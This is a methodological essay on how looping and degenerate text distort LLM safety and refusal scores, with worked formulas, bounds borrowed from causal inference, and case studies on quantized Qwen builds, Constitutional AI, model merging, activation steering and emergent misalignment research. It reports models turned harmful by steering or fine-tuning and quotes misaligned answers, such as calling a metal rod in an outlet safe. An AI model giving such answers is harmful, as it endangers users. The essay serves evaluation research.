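How a judge labels loops matters most when one arm contains more of them than the other. The loops in the opening example are a confound in a loose sense of the word. Researchers use the word for several different problems, and fixing one may not fix the others.

| Problem | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The arms differ in set-up | The baseline runs at 16 bits and the fine-tuned model runs as a 4-bit build | Use the same format, template, prompt length and decoding setting in both arms |
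| The method itself breaks text | Fine-tuning makes the model loop, which changes its score | Report the degeneration rate, and compare the arms on prompts where both gave coherent answers |
| The judge makes errors | The judge labels loops as compliance | Give broken text its own label, or estimate the judge's error rates in each arm |

A confounder, in the strict sense, is a separate cause that differs between the arms and also affects the outcome. Only a difference in set-up fits this definition. For example, a 4-bit build can both raise the degeneration rate and shift refusal, so a researcher who uses it in only one arm cannot separate its effect from the method's. Whether a difference is a confounder can also depend on the question. The length of a system prompt is a confounder when testing whether the prompt's principles work, but it is part of the method when deciding whether to use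 that prompt as it stands.

If the method itself breaks the text, the resulting change in the score is a real effect of the method, but not an effect on what the model is willing to do. Using the same set-up for every method won't remove this effect, and adjusting for broken text afterwards is risky. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) warns that adjusting for something the treatment may have changed is almost always a bad idea. Its example is a study of how education affects wages that includes only people with jobs, although education also affects who has a job.

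### Splitting the score into its parts

Let d be the degeneration rate in one arm, c the compliance rate among its coherent answers, and m the share of its degenerate answers that the judge calls compliant. The compliance rate that a paper reports is then

r = (1 − d)·c + d·m.

In the opening example, c was 20% in both arms. Counting the loops as safe set m to 0%, and counting them as unsafe set it to 100%. If m were also 20%, the loops would not change the score.

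When two arms A and B have the same c and the same m, the gap between their scores is

r_B − r_A = (d_B − d_A)·(m − c).

The sign depends on whether the judge passes degenerate answers more or less often than the model complies when it is coherent. The same loops and the same judge can therefore make one model look less safe and another look safer. Suppose a method raises the degeneration rate from 0% to 30% and the judge calls half of the degenerate answers compliant:

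| Compliance among coherent answers, both arms | Score without the method | Score with the method | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 22% | 12 points less safe |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | none |
| 90% | 90% | 78% | 12 points safer |

Equal degeneration rates also distort the comparison. If 30% of answers loop in both arms and m is the same in both, a 20-point difference among coherent answers shrinks to 14 points in the score.

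Nadaf (2026) reports such a reversal in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Nadaf pushed the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct towards a reckless persona and measured how often its answers were misaligned. An answer counted as misaligned only if the judge gave it at least 50 out of 100 for coherence, so m was zero by definition. As the dose rose from 0.3 to 0.5, the share of coherent answers fell from 98% to 5%, and the misaligned rate fell from 45.4% to 5.4%. The lower misaligned rate therefore does not show that the stronger push made the model safe again, and Nadaf warns against comparing rates at such high doses with the others.

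### Correcting the judge's errors

Researchers can estimate how often a judge is wrong and correct the score. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a standard method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. People label a sample of answers, and the researcher uses their labels to estimate two figures: q₁, the share of truly compliant answers that the judge calls compliant, and q₀, the share of all other answers that it calls non-compliant. If the judge calls a share p of the answers compliant, the corrected rate is

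θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Suppose a judge labels 95% of coherent answers correctly, whether they comply or refuse, but labels 80% of loops as compliant. The baseline never loops and complies 20% of the time. The judge labels 23% of its answers as compliant, and correcting for the judge's error rates brings this back to 20%. With the method, 30% of answers loop and 20% of the rest comply, so 14% of all answers give real help. The judge labels 40% as compliant. Correcting this with the error rates measured on the baseline only lowers it to 39%. Error rates measured on the method's own answers, where q₀ is only about 69%, give the correct 14%.

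*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing a calibration across models assumes that the judge makes the same errors on each. Unequal degeneration breaks that assumption. The correction also becomes unstable when q₀ + q₁ is close to 1, which would happen if most outputs in an arm were loops and the judge passed most of them.

### What the totals for Qwen3-1.7B can and cannot show

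The formula applies to a real case, the 4-bit build of Qwen3-1.7B that looped on so many SORRY-Bench prompts. Agnihotri and colleagues tested it along with the 16-bit original and two milder builds on 450 prompts, each accompanied by five examples. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged whether each answer complied, and the 3-gram rule separately flagged incoherent answers. The paper reports both totals but not their overlap, so we can calculate only a range for the number of answers that were both coherent and compliant.

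For the original model, the judge labeled 255 answers compliant and the rule flagged 14. Between 241 and 255 coherent answers therefore complied, depending on how many of the flagged answers were among the 255. For the 4-bit build (INT4), the judge labeled 349 answers compliant and the rule flagged 189. At least 349 − 189 = 160 coherent answers complied, and at most 261 did, because only 261 answers were coherent.

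| Version | Judged compliant | Flagged incoherent | Coherent and compliant, share of all prompts | Compliant, share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 255 (56.7%) | 14 (3.1%) | 53.6–56.7% | 55.3–58.5% |
| INT8 | 269 (59.8%) | 17 (3.8%) | 56.0–59.8% | 58.2–62.1% |
| AWQ | 271 (60.2%) | 34 (7.6%) | 52.7–60.2% | 57.0–65.1% |
| INT4 | 349 (77.6%) | 189 (42.0%) | 35.6–58.0% | 61.3–100% |

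The reported compliance rate rose by 21 points between the original model and the INT4 build. As a share of all prompts, coherent compliance changed by somewhere between a 21-point fall and a 4-point rise. As a share of coherent answers, it rose by between 3 and 45 points. The compliance rate among coherent answers seems closer to measuring willingness, but it has its own problem, explained below.

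The judge must have counted at least 88 of the flagged answers as compliant, since it found 349 compliant answers and only 261 answers were coherent. So m was at least 47%. Some of these flagged answers may have been real compliance in a repetitive form, such as a long list of insults, because the 3-gram rule also flags lists.

When c, m and d all differ between two arms, the gap in their scores splits exactly into

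r_B − r_A = (1 − d̄)·(c_B − c_A) + d̄·(m_B − m_A) + (m̄ − c̄)·(d_B − d_A),

where a bar means the average of the two arms. The terms give the contributions of the coherent answers, of the judge's treatment of broken ones, and of the number of broken ones. Two extreme cases fit the Qwen totals equally well:

| Flagged answers that the judge called compliant | Coherent answers | Judge's treatment of broken answers | More broken answers | Total |
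|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, in both versions | +4.7 | 0 | +16.2 | +20.9 |
| As few as the totals allow | +32.2 | +10.5 | −21.8 | +20.9 |

The truth is probably nearer the upper row, because the lower one would hold only if every coherent answer from the INT4 build complied. If so, most of the apparent loss of safety came from broken text. Other results suggest that the build had mainly lost the ability to write. Its score on a set of programming tasks fell from 41% to 9%, while its scores on multiple-choice tests, where it only had to rank given answers, fell by about 5 points at most. Agnihotri and colleagues attribute the pattern to a collapse of coherence.

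The AWQ build is a less obvious case. It produced 20 more flagged answers than the original and 16 more that the judge called compliant, so broken text could account for the whole increase in compliance. That increase, under 4 percentage points on 450 prompts, could also be due to chance, and the study had no repeated runs or confidence intervals.

### Why dropping broken answers compares different prompts

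Many researchers avoid the labelling problem by leaving degenerate answers out. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), for example, excludes corrupted answers from every rate, and its measure of broader harm also requires a coherence score above 50. This removes m from the formula, but the two arms may then cover different prompts.

Suppose a model would refuse 60 of 100 requests and carry out 40, with or without the method being tested. All the baseline's answers are coherent, so its compliance rate is 40%. With the method, 30 answers loop, and the researcher drops them.

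| Answers that the loops replace | Coherent refusals left | Coherent compliance left | Filtered compliance rate | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 refusals, 12 compliant answers | 42 | 28 | 40% | none |
| 6 refusals, 24 compliant answers | 54 | 16 | 23% | 17 points safer |
| 24 refusals, 6 compliant answers | 36 | 34 | 49% | 9 points less safe |

The method did not change which requests the model would carry out. It looks safer in the middle row because most of the prompts lost to loops are ones on which the model complies, and the baseline's 40% still includes those prompts. On the 70 prompts that remain, the baseline's compliance rate is also 23%. Loops would produce this pattern if they were more common on harder tasks, as they are in mathematics.

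*Post-treatment problems* (2025) explains the bias in general terms. Whether an answer is coherent depends on the method and on other things, such as the difficulty of the request. Keeping only the coherent answers links the method to those other things, even if the researcher assigned the method at random.

Whether invalid answers count as wrong can also change a ranking. In *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026), a test of language models on Chinese astrology, Kimi-K3 came first, GLM-5.3 second and Qwen3.8-Max third when invalid answers counted as wrong. When they were excluded, Qwen3.8-Max came first. The paper does not offer the second ranking as a replacement, because that ranking depends on which requests the models completed successfully.

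### Bounds for prompts that stay coherent

Medical researchers face the same problem when patients die during a trial. *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (Rubin, 2006) discusses a trial of a drug's effect on quality of life, where patients who have died have no quality of life to measure. *Estimation of Causal Effects via Principal Stratification* (Zhang and Rubin, 2003) argues that such an outcome is not missing, because there is no hidden value to recover. Similarly, a pure loop contains neither a refusal nor compliance that a better judge could find.

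In 2002, Frangakis and Rubin proposed a solution called principal stratification. Their method groups patients by whether they would survive under each treatment, and estimates the treatment's effect on those who would survive under both. But each patient receives only one treatment. As *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) points out, random assignment reveals the survival rate under each treatment but not how many people would survive under both. Without further assumptions, researchers can only calculate bounds.

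Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) analyzes a trial of 861 patients with lung injuries. Some were ventilated with smaller breaths than usual, and the outcome was whether patients could breathe unaided by day 28. Among survivors, 16.8% of those who received smaller breaths could do so, compared with 21.3% of the others. But smaller breaths also kept more patients alive, and the additional survivors may have been the sickest. If everyone who would survive the usual treatment would also survive with smaller breaths, the effect on patients who would survive either way lies between −17.6 and −1.9 percentage points. Allowing for sampling error widens this range to between −26.7 and +3.9, so the effect could be in either direction.

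Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed bounds for outcomes such as wages, which researchers see only for people with jobs. Lee studied Job Corps, an American training programme that changed who had a job. He estimated what share of the employed participants had a job because of the programme, then removed that share from the bottom of their wage distribution for one bound and from the top for the other. At week 90, the estimated effect on wages was between 4.2% and 4.3%, even though wages were missing for about 54% of people. The gap between the bounds depends on how much the programme changed the employment rate, not on how many wages are missing.

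A comparison between two arms can be biased even if their degeneration rates are equal. Lee's result assumes that the treatment affects employment in only one direction, but a method could both repair and break answers. If it repairs 20 broken answers and breaks 20 others, the degeneration rate stays the same but the coherent answers cover different prompts.

For Qwen3-1.7B, the corresponding assumption is that every prompt with a coherent INT4 answer also has a coherent 16-bit answer. Then 261 prompts are coherent in both versions, 175 only in the original and 14 in neither. The bounds for the 261 follow from the totals:

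- The INT4 build complied on between 160 and all 261 of them.
- The original complied on at most 255, its total number of compliant answers.
- The original complied on at least 66. It gave at least 241 coherent, compliant answers, and at most 175 of those can belong to prompts on which the INT4 build broke.

The effect of quantization on these prompts is therefore between (160 − 255)/261, or −36 percentage points, and (261 − 66)/261, or +75 percentage points. The quantized build could be much less or much more compliant than the original, and sampling error would widen the range.

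The assumption is plausible but might be wrong for a few prompts, since a small change in the weights can end a loop as well as start one. Dropping it makes little difference here. At least 436 + 261 − 450 = 247 prompts must still be coherent in both versions, and the bounds become −41 and +79 points. Lee explains that Zhang and Rubin's method gives informative bounds in such cases only if the coherent shares of the two arms sum to more than 100%. Two arms that each give degenerate output on half of their prompts would fail this condition.

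### What paired answers add

The same prompt can be tested under both treatments, which is often impossible with a patient. Most teams already send the same prompts to every arm, so they only need to save each answer's labels and match them by prompt. The table shows two invented sets of paired results, both of which fit the published Qwen totals if the judge labeled every flagged answer compliant.

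| Answer at 16 bits → answer at INT4 | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Complied → complied | 150 | 100 |
| Complied → refused | 10 | 0 |
| Refused → complied | 10 | 60 |
| Refused → refused | 91 | 101 |
| Complied → degenerate | 81 | 141 |
| Refused → degenerate | 94 | 34 |
| Degenerate → degenerate | 14 | 14 |

If a researcher drops broken answers, compliance rises in both sets from 241 of 436 coherent answers (55%) to 160 of 261 (61%). On the 261 prompts that both builds answered coherently, however, compliance doesn't change in Set 1 and rises by 23 points in Set 2. The filtered comparison understates the rise in Set 2 because most of the INT4 build's broken answers were to prompts where the original had complied, as the rows ending in "degenerate" show.

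Recording whether each coherent answer complied, without matching the prompts, would help less. It would narrow the Qwen range from 111 points to 67.

Pairing may also show that the filter introduced little bias. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured harmful behaviour among coherent answers only. They warn that these may be a skewed subset, and the coherent share of Qwen3-8B's answers fell by an average of 26.5 points. When they recalculated the effects using only items scored both before and after fine-tuning, the ranking of 752 results barely changed (rank correlation 1.00). This is reassuring about the rankings, but they sampled ten answers to each free-form prompt, so a prompt could stay in the comparison even if most of its answers were incoherent.

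A paired result applies only to the prompts on which both arms are coherent, so the researcher should report how many there are. In the Qwen case, they would make up at most 58% of the test, and would probably be the easier prompts. A researcher who needs a figure for all prompts can count pure loops as harmless, but the result then depends partly on the model's ability to write coherently.

With sampling, selection can also happen within a single prompt. Suppose a model refuses in five of ten answers and begins to comply in the other five, three of which turn into loops. Two of the seven coherent answers comply (29%), although half of all the answers began to comply. Matching by prompt does not correct this, because the prompt is the same in both arms. The researcher would have to read how the broken answers began, or generate them again under settings that keep the text coherent.

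## Alignment methods that damage the text they are judged on

All of these corrections require a count of the broken answers in each arm. Studies of alignment methods often omit it, even when the researchers noticed that training had made the model's text worse. Readers can still use the published figures to work out how much of a safety result broken text could explain.

### Constitutional AI on Llama 3-8B

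Constitutional AI is a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022 for a model with about 52 billion parameters. People write a short list of principles, and the model criticises and revises its own answers to follow them. Developers fine-tune the model on the revised answers. They then have a language model pick the less harmful of two answers to the same request, and train the model on those choices.

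In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) applied Constitutional AI to Llama 3-8B, using 10,000 revised conversations for fine-tuning and about 5,000 pairs of answers for direct preference optimization. The attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful instructions, fell from 71% to 42%. But the trained model began to loop. One answer ended by wishing the user a great day again and again, in slightly different words.

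Zhang traced the loops to the fine-tuning data, where many revised answers contained repeated emojis. This agrees with what Li and colleagues found about repetitive training text, but Zhang did not retrain the model on clean data to confirm the cause. Zhang also did not report how often the model looped.

A rough check is still possible. Suppose the training did not change how often coherent answers comply, and the judge counted every degenerate answer as harmless. The rate would then fall from 71% to 42% only if a share d of answers broke, where

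d = 1 − 42/71 = 41%.

That seems too high. The loops that Zhang describes come after the answer, so harmful instructions followed by a looping farewell would probably still count as a successful attack. The helpfulness scores also suggest less damage. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 ordinary two-turn conversations graded from 1 to 10, the average score for the first turn fell only from 6.84 to 6.63. If 41% of first answers had been worthless and scored 1, the average would have been about 4.5. Broken text therefore probably doesn't explain most of the fall in attack success, unless harmful requests cause it far more often than ordinary ones.

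The second-turn score fell much further, from 5.28 to 4.28. Repetition loops may explain this drop better than refusals do. By the second turn, the model's first answer is in its context, and any repeated text there makes further repetition more likely. Zhang suggests that helpfulness fell because the model declines some toxic questions, but MT-Bench contains few questions that a model would have reason to refuse.

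*Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, a follow-up by Zhang, used GPT-4o-mini to clean the model-written data before each of the two training stages. Zhang told it to reduce loops to a single copy and remove emojis and cut-off fragments, without changing whether an answer refused. Zhang also defined a tail-loop rate, the share of answers that end in a sentence or 4-gram that occurred earlier in the same answer.

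But Zhang had not yet applied this measure, or the attack test, to the new models. The claim that they are free of collapse depends on training curves, such as a rise in preference accuracy from 32% to 68%. These curves are weak evidence because, as Zhang notes, they match part of the curves from the original run, which produced the looping model. The new run also used almost twice as many preference pairs, so even if the new model does not loop, cleaning may not be the only reason.

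Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) don't report a degeneration rate either in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* They prompted four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to criticise and rewrite their own answers to 90 harmful requests, but did no constitutional training. Harm fell most in the two Llama-based models and less in Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5.

Extra tests suggest one reason for the difference. Before the experiment, the researchers had removed each model's refusal direction, so that any safety gain would come from the self-critique. This hardly affected the Llama-based models, but it cut Qwen2.5's score on a test of moral judgement from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to chance. The damaged model answered "no" almost every time it was asked whether something was wrong. Qwen2.5's weak result may therefore reflect this damage more than an undamaged copy's ability to criticise itself.

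### Model merging

In the simplest kind of merging, a researcher takes a model's weights before alignment training, A, and after it, B, and computes

merged weights = A + s(B − A).

Values of s between 0 and 1 give a model between the two, which is called interpolation. Values above 1 give extrapolation, which goes past the aligned model in the same direction in the hope of getting more of whatever the training added.

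Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, tested three merging methods on sixteen models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They found that merging can cause local text degeneration even when overall performance seems to improve. Some of these models were far too large for a laptop, so the problem may not be limited to small models.

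An average score can easily hide such damage. Suppose a model's answers to 100 prompts score 7.0 on average. Merging raises the scores of 95 answers to 7.5 and turns the other five into loops that score 1. The new average is about 7.2, so the merged model looks better although it now fails on one prompt in twenty. On a safety test, a judge that counts loops as harmless would even add them to the improvement.

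A higher average after merging is therefore good evidence about the typical answer but not about the worst ones. Reporting a merged model's degeneration rate at several values of s would help. If the safety score and the degeneration rate start to rise at the same value, the safety gain is suspect.

### The coherence filter in research on emergent misalignment

Research on emergent misalignment has a standard way of dealing with broken text. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on a narrow task, writing insecure code, could give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the usual filter, which it takes from that work and from a later paper by Turner and colleagues. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and again for coherence. An answer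 counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. (Some studies also include an alignment score of exactly 30.)

An experiment by Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, shows why such a filter is useful. They repeatedly trained models on their predecessors' outputs to test whether a trait would grow, and it rarely did. In one exception, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model started from 24 examples of superstitious optimism, and its score for that trait eventually rose to about the maximum. By then, the model could no longer write a sentence about the theme, and its answers were mostly repeated emojis associated with luck, which the judge correctly scored as matching the trait.

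The coherence score fell sharply in that run, so a filter based on it would have caught the problem. The score fell much less in a run with preference training, even though the answers had shrunk to short, repetitive sentences. Roe and colleagues therefore also measured sentence length and computed perplexity on short blocks of text, scoring each block without the text before it. With this method, a loop can't lower the perplexity by repeating text from earlier blocks.

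One weakness of the filter is that studies treat the answers it rejects differently. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in misalignment research, describes two models fine-tuned on harmless data about preferences. Each gave 1,200 answers.

| Training data | Coherent answers | Misaligned answers | Share of coherent answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic preferences | 918 | 54 | 5.9% | 4.5% |
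| Scatological preferences | 1,039 | 47 | 4.5% | 3.9% |

The paper calculates its rates over coherent answers only, which gives a difference of 1.4 percentage points between the models. Over all answers, the difference is only 0.6 points. More than half of the apparent difference therefore comes from how many answers the filter removed.

Some studies also remove refusals. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the judge may return the word "refusal" instead of an alignment score, and the analysis drops any answer without a numeric score. Suppose 5 of 100 answers are misaligned, and a safety method then turns 50 of the aligned answers into refusals. The misaligned share of the scored answers doubles from 5% to 10%, although the number of misaligned answers stays the same.

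The coherence score also mixes different kinds of failure. The judge prompt in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* specifies a low score for nonsensical or irrelevant answers, so a fluent answer to the wrong question may be removed along with repetitive loops. The paper says the threshold also excludes refusals, but a clear refusal is coherent and should pass. The threshold of 50 is a convention, and one variant in *Conditional misalignment* uses 99 instead, which would probably remove many readable but clumsy answers from a small model.

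The most serious criticism concerns answers that pass the filter. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a post about a student project at Georgia Tech, describes a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B that the team fine-tuned on several ordinary datasets. The usual judge found emergent misalignment in the results. When the team read the answers, many turned out to have other faults:

- After training on fiction, the model answered serious questions in the style of a story.
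- After training on structured output, it replied to conversational questions with database queries or JSON, a data format.
- After training on customer-support dialogues, it told a user that putting a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet was safe.

The last answer is dangerous, but the team attributes it to missing knowledge. When they gave the judge a description of the training data and told it to look only for a general change in character, measured misalignment fell in every case, though they still found traces of it in some models.

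One of the original paper's authors replied that they had refined their judge prompt by reading many answers, and that it included a rule for models that respond with irrelevant code. The author considered misclassified answers less of a problem for showing that emergent misalignment exists than for claiming that one model has more of it than another. Comparing alignment methods involves the second kind of claim.

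### Steering of activations

Stronger steering usually makes answers less coherent. Across the many behaviours covered in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered answers had an average coherence of 49.3, just below the usual passing cutoff of 50. Prompting for the same behaviours gave an average of about 88.

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) report both measures in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. They steered Qwen3.5-27B with a vector that makes it more harmful, and counted an answer only if it was harmful and scored above 50 for coherence. The table shows three of their five steering strengths, with 313 harmful requests at each.

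| Steering strength | Coherent answers | Coherent and harmful | Share of all answers | Share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 63 | 40 | 12.8% | 63% |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The share of all answers peaked at 37.4% at a strength of 2.5. It was lower at 3 and zero at 5, but by then the model had almost stopped producing usable text, and Cao and colleagues warn against treating the decline as a return to safe behaviour. Nadaf's persona experiment showed the same pattern.

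The paper also reports results for a vector derived from a model trained on secure code. The model steered with this vector gave no harmful answers to the same requests, and all 313 answers were coherent. The safety score is the same as in the last row of the table, but because the answers were coherent, here it is good evidence that the steering did not make the model harmful.

Too much steering can also make a model look less safe if the test counts refusals. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that steering Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B towards refusal at first made them refuse more unsafe requests. Refusal rates peaked at 40% to 77% for the smaller model and 90% to 95% for the larger one, depending on the test set, then fell to nearly zero as the steering got stronger. The paper suggests that strong steering disrupts the model's reasoning.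 If so, the models were probably producing broken text instead of complying, but a refusal rate alone can't confirm this.

A coherence filter has to suit the behaviour that the steering promotes. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), which also steers models towards refusal, removes an answer if any of these conditions holds:

- It has fewer than five tokens.
- One token occurs more than 15 times in a row.
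- Its perplexity under the unsteered model exceeds e⁵, or about 148.

A model pushed too far towards refusal might well loop on a refusal, like the one repeated fifty times in the earlier example. That answer is long enough, never repeats one token back to back, and has low perplexity, so it would pass all three rules and count as an ordinary refusal. The short refusal "I can't." would probably fail the length rule. Adding one of the n-gram rules described earlier would catch the loop.

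More careful steering can avoid much of the damage. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered models of 27 and 70 billion parameters towards honesty or compassion while a system prompt told them to behave badly. They chose the settings that gave the highest score for the trait while keeping at least 90% of normal coherence, so the gains are unlikely to have come from broken text.

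Herbster and colleagues compared uniform steering, which changes every token's activations equally, with two methods that change only those on the wrong side of a boundary between good and bad behaviour. In five-turn conversations about honesty, all three methods kept a 70-billion-parameter model's coherence close to normal, but the uniformly steered model repeated much more from its earlier turns. A judge that rates the coherence of each answer separately can easily miss this repetition, so they also counted reused sentences and 4-grams across turns. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on small quantized models, which may tolerate less steering.

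### When an effect survives every denominator

Fine-tuning on harmless data is a good test of how much these problems matter. A researcher trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 ordinary assistant conversations to create a control model. The conversations had no system prompt, so Qwen's chat template added its default one to each, which names the model as Qwen and its maker as Alibaba Cloud.

The researcher then tested the tuned model on 26 questions, with and without this sentence in the system prompt, collecting 1,300 answers each time. The original model gave only coherent, aligned answers in both conditions. The tuned model did not:

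| Measure | With the sentence | Without it | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent answers | 83.4% | 96.7% | −13.3 |
| Misaligned share of coherent answers, averaged over questions | 4.99% | 2.08% | +2.91 |
| Misaligned share of coherent answers, all questions pooled | 4.24% | 1.91% | +2.33 |
| Misaligned share of all answers | 3.54% | 1.85% | +1.69 |

The second and third rows differ because averaging over questions gives each question the same weight, regardless of how many of its answers were coherent. The choice of measure considerably changes the size of the effect but not its direction.

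There is a good argument for taking such a result seriously. The model gave 46 coherent, misaligned answers with the sentence and 24 without it. The filter excludes loops and gibberish, so they can only lower this count, by replacing answers that would otherwise have been misaligned. The count rose even though 173 fewer answers were coherent, so the loss of coherent answers cannot have caused the increase.

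Hidden misalignment among the rejected answers is also unlikely to cancel the effect. The filter rejected 216 answers with the sentence and 43 without it. To close the gap, at least 22 of those 43 would have had to be misaligned, even if none of the 216 were. The researcher repeated the training with two other random seeds and found the effect again, with differences of 4.2 and 3.7 points on the measure in the second row.

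This argument addresses missing answers, but not answers that became more confused and still scored above 50 for coherence. The effect was 0.04 points on the eight standard questions, which ask about matters such as values and power, and 4.2 points on the 18 questions the researcher added, many of which ask for practical advice. A muddled answer about money or safety can be harmful even if the model's values are unchanged, as in the electrical outlet example. One answer counted as misaligned favoured borrowing on a credit card to buy more of a falling stock, and it scored only 60 for coherence. Recomputing the results with a higher coherence cutoff, such as 80, would show how much of the effect depends on answers like this.

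The argument is also much weaker when a method appears to make a model safer. Broken text alone can lower the harmful share of all answers and, as the earlier filtering examples showed, of coherent answers too. A safety gain like the one on Llama 3-8B could therefore appear in both measures without any change in the model's tendency to comply with harmful requests.

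## Separating fluency repair from value change

To interpret a safety gain like the one on Llama 3-8B, researchers have to vary fluency and safety training separately. A method that only repairs fluency lowers the degeneration rate, but among requests that get coherent answers both with and without the method, the model still refuses the same ones. A method that changes values changes which of these requests the model refuses, mostly in one direction, whether or not the degeneration rate moves. Many methods probably do some of both.

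The compliance rate among coherent answers can't distinguish fluency repair from value change, because a repair also changes which prompts get coherent answers. The comparison has to use only the prompts that get coherent answers in both arms.

### Antidoom

A repair with no safety content is useful for such experiments. Antidoom, which Liquid AI published in July 2026, is the best candidate so far. It first runs the span detector described earlier on low-temperature answers to hard mathematics and coding prompts. When the detector finds a loop, Antidoom locates the first token of the first repeat. In the earlier example, "The first step is the first step is", that token is the second "the".

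The program then looks up which other tokens the model considered likely at that point, such as "to", and keeps up to 20 of them. Each training example consists of the text so far, one rejected token and the chosen alternatives. The training method, final token preference optimization (FTPO), comes from Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, who developed it to remove overused phrases such as "voice barely above a whisper". If the rejected token has score y_r and an alternative has score y_c, the lead of the alternative is Δ_c = y_c − y_r, and training minimizes

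L = Σ w_c ln(1 + exp(k − Δ_c)) / Σ w_c,

where k is the lead that training aims for. The weight w_c is (k − Δ_c)/k, limited to the range from 0 to 1, so an alternative stops contributing once its lead reaches k. Two further penalties keep the scores near those of the original model. They let the rejected and chosen tokens move fairly freely but hold the rest of the vocabulary tightly in place.

Final token preference optimization (FTPO) lowers writing quality less than ordinary preference training does, at least for overused phrases. In Gemma-3-12B, Paech and colleagues used FTPO to remove 83% to 92% of the banned phrases and kept writing quality within 1% of the original. Direct preference optimization (DPO) on the same pairs removed 80% to 82% and lowered quality by 6 to 15 points.

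Antidoom cut the share of answers with loops from 10.2% to 1.4% on an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B, one of Liquid AI's own models. It cut the share from 22.9% to 1% on Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding. Benchmark scores rose for both models. Liquid AI attributes its own model's gains entirely to having fewer loops, since the model learned nothing new about mathematics or code from the training data.

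The repair also changed the company's conclusion about temperature. Before the repair, the LFM model scored better at higher temperatures because it looped less often, though this result seems to support the common advice to sample reasoning models at a high temperature. After the repair, the model did better with nearly greedy decoding, and its score dropped at temperature 1.

When Lazaridis and colleagues tried Antidoom on Qwen3.5-4B, it reduced the loops across 400 prompts from 181 to none, as counted by Liquid AI's detector. However, 113 of the 181 answers that had looped still ran until the token limit, so a safety judge might still have nothing useful to label. Training for a full pass through the data, instead of stopping early, left 26 loops and sharply lowered six of seven capability scores. On Gemma 4 E4B, which yielded only about a tenth as many training pairs, the repair ended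 four loops and started four others.

### Whether the repair itself shifts refusal

Liquid AI reports loop rates and benchmark scores but no refusal test. In the LFM model, "So", "Alternatively", "Wait" and "But" together began about 13% of loops. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) describes words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" as markers of where a reasoning model checks its work or tries another approach. A model might use the same words to reconsider a harmful request, so training against them could weaken refusals, and a refusal test would help check for this. Liquid AI limits how often these words appear as rejected tokens, because suppressing them too much harms reasoning.

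How much this matters depends on when refusal or compliance is determined in a reasoning model. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, predicted refusal or compliance from a model's activations before it had written any visible reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of about 88%. That suggests that changing later tokens would rarely change the outcome. But *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that the outcome varies much less when the reasoning text is held fixed, so the reasoning must have some influence. The two findings are compatible because that level of accuracy leaves room for the reasoning to decide borderline requests, which are the most likely to flip between two arms.

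Fine-tuning on harmless data can change how a model refuses. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using only harmless data. In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. The judge had a separate label for incoherent answers, so they cannot have inflated these figures much.

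Training on general instructions from Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA versions of the seven main models, while training on school mathematics or medical exam questions mostly did not. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after training on mathematics. Changing only the random seed changed compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

Cao and colleagues also fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier, on each original model's activations and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every version. The models had kept the information about which requests were harmful but carried those requests out anyway. By the definition above, this is a value change, even though nothing in the training data concerned harm.

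Antidoom trains more gently than this, with a learning rate 10 to 50 times lower and only one token per example, but it adjusts more parts of the model and can use up to 20,000 training pairs. Even a short run could weaken refusal. In the runs where refusal weakened, compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points after 25 of 200 training steps, or about 200 examples. A reasonable guess is that Antidoom has little effect on refusal, but the effect needs to be measured.

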